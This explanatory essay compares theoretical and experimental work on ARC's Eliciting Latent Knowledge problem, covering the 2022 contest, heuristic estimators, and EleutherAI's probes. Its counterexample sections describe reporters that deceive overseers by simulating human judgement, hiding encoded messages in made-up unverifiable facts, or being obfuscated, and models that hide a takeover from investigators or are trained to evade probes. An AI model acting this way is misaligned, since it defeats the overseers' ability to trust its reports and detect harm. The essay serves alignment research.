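The same footage could come from a world where the diamond is safe or from one where a thief has taken it and rigged the camera. The human simulator gives the same answers in both worlds, but the direct translator does not. Some entrants in the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) 2022 contest therefore suggested rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. ARC answered all these proposals with one counterexample. A bad reporter can estimate the probability a person would assign to each possible world, then pick one using the predictor's activations as a source of random numbers.

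Suppose a person who saw the footage would be 95% sure that the diamond was in place. The randomising reporter then answers "stolen" in about one such situation in 20, so its answers vary a good deal. But it picks those situations at random, so it has only a 5% chance of reporting a real hidden theft. If the human simulator is much simpler than the direct translator, this randomising version of it is too, so a penalty for complexity won't remove it.

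By ARC's standard this was a good result, because one argument ruled out a group of strategies before anyone had written code for them. An experimenter learns from it only that the failure is possible. She could train a reporter with the reward for variety and check whether its extra "stolen" answers match thefts she has staged. If they did, she would probably keep using the method, while ARC would still reject it.

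Suppose a probe's accuracy on questions that people can check rises from 84% to 90%. An experimenter would count this as progress if the gain also appeared on new data and other models. By ARC's standard, it is progress only if the experiment also supports an assumption that a builder needs, because a human simulator could score just as well. A fall in accuracy might interest ARC more, if it came from a reporter that gave wrong answers despite having the information to answer correctly. Experimenters therefore get more credit for finding failures than successes under ARC's standard.

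Theorists and experimenters can also judge an impossibility result differently. By ARC's standard, Friedl and colleagues' theorem about systems that imitate their evaluators is progress because it helps explain why ELK is hard. An experimenter may reply that the theorem doesn't show how often real training goes wrong.

Cryptography suggests a more serious barrier. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This is a way of rewriting any program so that an observer with realistic computing power can learn nothing from the code beyond what the program outputs for each input. The researcher Mike Winer wrote in the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that if someone could hide a network's workings like this, standard ways of analysing its weights would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC had used a similar idea in the contest,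 where some entrants proposed identifying a human simulator by how easily it could be adapted to predict human behaviour. ARC answered that training might produce an obfuscated simulator that nobody could adapt.

For ARC this is a useful discovery, because it suggests that researchers should watch structure form during training instead of trying to decipher the finished network. An experimenter has less reason to change her approach, because nobody has deliberately scrambled the networks she studies and her probes do find information in them. She would have more reason to worry if developers began training models against her probes, since that might reward a model for hiding information.

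### How alike are present and future models?

Experimenters and theorists don't divide neatly over whether future models will resemble present ones. Steinhardt's argument that experimental findings often last fits the expectation that they will, but Christiano, a theorist, has recently expressed a similar expectation. He came back to ARC as executive director in 2026, and in *Returning to ARC* he judged that his 2016 description of advanced AI was a good description of 2026. He expects the changes between now and broadly superhuman AI to be, if anything, smaller than those of the past ten years. He sees no conceptually new step between a model that tries to hack into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to get reward and one that would try to take over the US government.

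Christiano expects the important change to come when people can't recognise malicious behaviour even after an adviser they don't trust has pointed it out, because monitoring then stops working. Nobody knows when that will happen, and he thinks many methods might fail together. Burns similarly argued that people could supervise GPT-3 but not its much stronger successors. They differ more about what to do next. Burns looked for a method that never needs human judgement and tested it on existing models, whereas ARC looked for one that would work however the model reasons.

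If Christiano is right about how little models will change, experiments on today's models should be informative about many other questions. He has moved partly towards this view. He thinks that in 2016 he underrated scientific understanding compared with inventing new methods, and that it should now make up the large majority of alignment work.

### How much time will there be?

Someone who expects several years between the first clear failure and the real danger can wait for the failure and study it. Christiano doubts there will be that much time. He expects that if existing methods break down, efforts to slow AI development will delay it by months or years, not decades, and he thinks a delay of four years is less likely than not.

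He also expects that period to be chaotic. Immediate threats will take up most of people's attention, and AI systems may produce conceptual research that only looks good in the short term. Even very capable systems may struggle to divide the work so that it can be finished in a few months, and people may not understand their solutions quickly enough to trust them. Researchers could do some of this thinking now. He allows that watching methods fail might suggest how to fix them, but he wouldn't count on it.

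An experimenter could accept this whole argument and still prefer to find the failures sooner, for example by building models that already have them. The shortage of time is a reason to start early, but not necessarily with theory.

### Is a smaller risk worth having without a guarantee?

Christiano guesses there is a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, he explained that "break down" means developers could no longer use the methods to get competitive work out of an AI system without it taking over. In the remaining cases, the methods could work in principle, but developers might still apply them badly. He called this possibility one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC.

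An invented example shows how the comparison works. Suppose there is a 25% chance that existing methods break down, in which case the risk of a takeover is 50%. If they don't break down, the risk is 10%. The total risk is

0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10% = 20%

Experimenters who improve existing methods enough to lower that 10% to 9% reduce the total by 0.75 percentage points. Theorists who have a one-in-ten chance of halving the 50% reduce the total by about 0.6 points on average. The two projects are worth about the same, although the experimenters offer no guarantee and the theorists will probably fail. If the chance of a breakdown were 40%, the theorists would reduce the total by 1 point on average and the experimenters by 0.6. Nobody can measure that chance, so reasonable people can rank the projects differently.

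Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. He thinks its work over the next few years might cut the risk of AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. He would accept a gamble of this kind even though it is far from guaranteed to work.

One commenter thought Christiano was too generous to existing methods. The commenter believed that most of what companies call alignment is ordinary reinforcement learning with rewards adjusted by hand, and that no technique now in use has a chance of working on much stronger systems. Christiano thought adjustments to training were more likely to help. If the commenter is right, measured gains on today's models are worth little, and the case for looking for something new is stronger than it would be under Christiano's own estimates.

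### Does the paper game give reliable feedback?

Many machine learning researchers told Christiano and colleagues that theoretical alignment research has too weak a connection to real risks and poor feedback loops, so theorists rarely find out whether they are right. Christiano and colleagues shared many of these concerns. They agreed that robust progress is very hard without something like experiments or proofs, and they suspected that many questions in alignment theory are subtly mis-posed.

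They nevertheless thought that the builder-breaker game gives strong enough feedback. They work only with strategies and counterexamples that they believe they can make precise, so they rarely argue about whether a strategy "really solves the problem". If they try to make an idea precise and can't, they treat this as a failure to learn from. They also said that, if one grants the worst-case assumption, they could trace every ELK counterexample to a situation in which a powerful AI system deliberately and irreversibly disempowers humanity.

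The paper game deals well with the worry that nobody will notice when a strategy is bad, because a breaker may point out a fatal flaw the same afternoon. It does less about the risk that all the breakers overlook the same flaw, because a person has to think of each one. An experiment on a real network can reveal a problem that nobody had thought of.

ARC's contest is some evidence that the range of strategies in the 2021 report wasn't peculiar to ARC. The contest brought in outside entrants, and most submissions explored approaches that ARC had also considered. ARC admitted that it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge. The contest doesn't show that ARC's verdicts were correct, because ARC judged the entries itself, with what it described as many fuzzy judgement calls and slightly inconsistent standards between the two halves of the contest. Some entrants also found counterexamples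 that were new to ARC.

Another check is whether newcomers can learn the method. One entrant, reviewing ARC's announcement of the report later, said that most of the value of ELK had come from seeing the game played, and called this style of thinking straightforward and elegant. A theorist who worked on ARC's later research from October 2023 to January 2025 had more trouble. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* explains that he volunteered to write public accounts of ARC's plans but kept putting this off, because he never managed to describe them in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Mark Xu, who had the fullest picture of them. A single round of the game may therefore give quick, clear feedback even when it is hard to tell whether the research as a whole is going in the right direction.

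### The forecast and the contest

Christiano and colleagues hoped that by the end of 2022 they would either be much closer to solving ELK or understand clearly what made it difficult. Their individual views differed, but Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists and a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would qualitatively change their picture of the problem.

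The Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran its contest in January and February 2022, offering $5,000 to $50,000 for a proposed strategy. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, along with 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. The awards totalled $274,000, and the average prize, excluding honourable mentions, was about $7,800. Holden Karnofsky wrote in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* that the contest existed mostly to find people ARC might hire, as it then consisted of only Christiano and Xu, so the number of prizes is a poor measure of how close anyone came to a solution.

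To win a prize, a proposal had to overcome every counterexample that ARC had listed so far. The largest group of winners suggested training the reporter to be useful to another AI system. In the most common version, the second system receives the reporter's answers and tries to guess the predictor's activations, and training rewards the reporter if its answers help. These winners hoped that an honest description of the world would be an especially simple and useful way to convey information.

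The breaker's first reply was that a reporter could hide information in its wording. It might output "the diamond is there" in some situations and "yes, it's still there" in others, and the second system could learn the code. Many entrants proposed fixes, such as allowing only short fixed answers and requiring them to be consistent with one another.

ARC then found a harder counterexample, in which the reporter hides its message in facts that nobody can check. For example, it could make up what is happening on the dark side of the moon and vary the story to encode the message. Designers could ban questions about the moon, but ARC thought the reporter would have similar freedom in any case where a person can't rule out tampering. ARC considered the existence of such freedom a substantial extra assumption about the world, so it still gave prizes to proposals that failed only under that assumption.

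The contest was productive by ARC's standard, since some proposals survived the old list and ARC had to find harder cases to defeat them. But no strategy survived the new list, and an experimenter would have had no measurements to record. One later reviewer of the announcement wrote that, as far as he knew, ELK was still an open problem. He valued the attention it had received partly because it gave people a better idea of how quickly the field makes progress.

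### From honest reporters to explanations

Later in 2022, ARC changed its focus and published a paper on formalising the presumption of independence, an open problem it called "currently central" to its approach to ELK. The presumption is a rule of thumb from mathematics for treating two quantities as unrelated until you find a reason they are related. ARC calls an argument that relies on it a heuristic argument. Such an argument doesn't prove its conclusion, but someone who finds an overlooked connection can correct it.

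ARC hoped to use such arguments for mechanistic anomaly detection, which means checking whether a model's output has its usual cause. Suppose researchers could show that the SmartVault's predictor usually forecasts a picture of the diamond because the diamond is on the pedestal and the camera is working. They could then check whether the same explanation accounts for a new forecast. In the hidden theft it wouldn't, because the picture depends on corrupted memory, so the system would raise an alarm. The owner wouldn't need a translation of everything the predictor knows, but she would have to work out whether the alarm meant a theft or something harmless and unusual.

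Jacob Hilton, now vice-president of research at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), described its focus as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithms inside a trained network, with formal verification, which proves that a program meets its specification. In a 2024 overview for ARC, he presented a more unified vision behind papers that could look unrelated. ARC also studied whether a defender can detect backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone plants in a model.

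Whether ARC met its 2022 forecast depends on how one reads the forecast. ARC had not solved ELK, and it had replaced its search for an honest reporter with a broader search for explanations of networks. This was arguably a qualitative change in its picture of the problem, and Christiano had given such a change a 25% chance. But the new picture depended on another open problem, so the change is weak evidence that ELK had become easier.

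### The work of 2025 and 2026

A visitor to ARC wrote in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) that it had a reputation as unusually theoretical, but much of its recent work produces predictions that a computer can check. The central idea, the matching sampling principle, is roughly that for any network architecture, some method of estimating a network's average behaviour from its weights does at least as well as running the network on random inputs, when averaged over random networks of that architecture.

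The typical error of random sampling shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs, so an estimate ten times as precise needs 100 times as many inputs. Sampling is even less useful for rare disasters. If a model would cause a catastrophe in one conversation out of 100 million, a million test conversations would have about a 99% chance of including no catastrophe. ARC hopes to estimate such a probability from the network's structure, then train the network to make the estimate small.

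According to Winer, ARC's estimators must never assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour, so they can't treat low loss on 100 inputs as a reason to expect low loss in general. The argument against counting successful experiments is similar, but ARC applies this rule to an algorithm, whose performance researchers can measure.

He illustrates the rule with a question about numbers. Let λ(i) be +1 if i has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The aim is to estimate the average of λ over all N = 2³⁰ numbers up to about a billion, after checking only m of them. Sampling and the mechanistic method use the same sum but divide it differently:

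sampling estimate = (1/m) · Σ λ(i)

mechanistic estimate = (1/N) · Σ λ(i)

Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds 520 with an even count and 480 with an odd count, so the sum is 40. Sampling gives an average of 0.04, meaning that about 52% of all the numbers have an even count. The mechanistic method starts from a reason to expect an equal split and treats each unchecked number as independent of the others. Its estimate is about 0.00000004, or almost exactly 50%. This estimate would be badly wrong if the presumption of independence failed, but ARC answers that the failure would then have a reason, which someone could add to the estimate.

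ARC accepts some sampling. Winer notes that nobody can deduce from first principles how often people ask a chatbot for homework help or relationship advice, so researchers have to measure it. He thinks sampling is safe here because training has optimised the model, but not the outside world, to look good to people and possibly to fool them. This distinction gives theorists a reason to distrust experiments on the model in particular.

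The best results so far concern random networks. Winer describes an algorithm that uses the weights of a multilayer perceptron, a simple kind of network, to estimate its average output more efficiently than sampling does. The algorithm tracks statistics about the activations layer by layer. The Alignment Research Center also set up the White-Box Estimation Challenge, which it ran with the competition platform AIcrowd, so that outsiders could try to improve its algorithms for random networks. An entry either beats the existing estimates or doesn't, so this contest depends much less on judgement than the one in 2022.

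Trained networks are much harder because training gives them structure that random networks lack. ARC wants to identify that structure as it forms and give it to the estimator, but Winer admits ARC doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial problem of this type. He says continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag". Christiano wrote in the comments on his post that ARC couldn't yet explain even the simplest networks, and that explaining the models in AlgZoo, a collection of tiny networks that perform algorithmic tasks, would be a huge milestone. Another commenter claimed to have computed the accuracy of a 432-parameter AlgZoo model exactly from its weights, but the code was private, so other readers couldn't check the claim.

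Despite these gaps, people at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) are fairly positive about the pace of progress. One researcher wrote that ARC's conceptual and theoretical progress in 2025 was the fastest since 2022, when the researcher first worked there as an intern. Christiano calls the present bet specific and falsifiable, and thinks that if it fails, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within six to twelve months, a period that hasn't ended yet. He thinks there is a less than 50% chance that explaining a network's behaviour is not much harder than finding that behaviour by training.

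Most of this work is about explaining networks in general, and the part nearest to ELK has received less attention. Winer says mechanistic anomaly detection is mostly a low priority for now and that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. He also describes the difference between making the world good and making the user think it is good as a real technical problem. That problem belongs to a part of the agenda on which ARC has recently spent very little time.

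Christiano returns to the hidden theft in one of his replies. He hopes to ask an estimator how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated an incident, and he expects the probability to jump when a model starts trying to take over. This fails if the model takes over in a way that investigators wouldn't notice. He suggests asking instead what they would find if they shut down all the AI systems and investigated at the most damning moment. He thinks an answer would be extremely valuable but "far from bulletproof", and that researchers will eventually need a way to refer to the causes of what they observe. So even if ARC's current approach works, it will still have to deal with a case like the hidden theft it started with.

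### What ARC's critics doubt

The former ARC theorist left very sceptical that the agenda could work. One of his main objections concerned what an explanation should leave unexplained. A language model learns that "Obama" often follows "Barack", and the data may be the only reason. But if an explanation may accept some patterns without explaining them, it might also accept "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to", and so hide the deception that researchers are trying to find.

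An ARC researcher first answered that a formal framework for explaining neural networks would be useful even without a solution to this problem. After discussing it with others, the researcher agreed that no realistic application could avoid the problem, because any model that raises real alignment problems will have learned from real-world data.

Christiano replied in 2026. ARC had earlier expected to treat some logical facts as brute, accepting without explanation that a queen is worth nine pawns in chess, for example. It now intends to explain everything in a purely computational system. It should be able to estimate how much losing its queen lowers a chess program's chance of winning, and do so more accurately than someone who simply plays out many games. Researchers would need brute facts only about data from the outside world, and they would prefer simple ones. "Obama follows Barack"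 is simple, but the claim that a model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself.

This makes the disagreement easier to test, because ARC can't excuse a failure in chess by calling the result a brute fact. It also postpones what worried the critic most, dealing with real-world data, which Christiano says isn't ARC's main focus now. The critic replied that he was no longer close enough to the work to respond constructively. He had thought there was a decent chance that the research would produce some neat empirical technique, even if it didn't solve alignment, and experimenters would count that as progress.

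Another commenter doubted that even a complete explanation of a network would be enough. Whether an employee has followed a manager's intentions depends on the request, its purpose, the manager's mistakes and the effects on other people. The commenter argued that the same is true of AI systems, so no fact inside the model would settle which differences matter. The objection is more serious for alignment as a whole than for ELK, because whether a diamond is in a room depends much less on anybody's intentions.

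### EleutherAI's project

EleutherAI, a research group known for its open language models, approached ELK experimentally. On its project page, it credits ARC with identifying the problem but describes it in practical terms. Researchers usually find out what a language model knows by asking it, which can mislead them. People often write false things, so the most likely continuation of a text isn't always true, and some research has found that fine-tuning on human feedback reduces honesty unless developers take steps to prevent it. EleutherAI planned to build on CCS.

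EleutherAI researchers also worked on the "quirky" models, and in those tests CCS did worse than most of the methods that used labels. By the experimenters' standard this was progress, because it gave other researchers a reason to prefer different methods and a set of models for comparing them. It did little for worst-case ELK, since ARC could already describe ways for each of those methods to fail. EleutherAI's project page still described the work as building on CCS in December 2025, two years after that comparison, so it is a poor guide to the project's current state.
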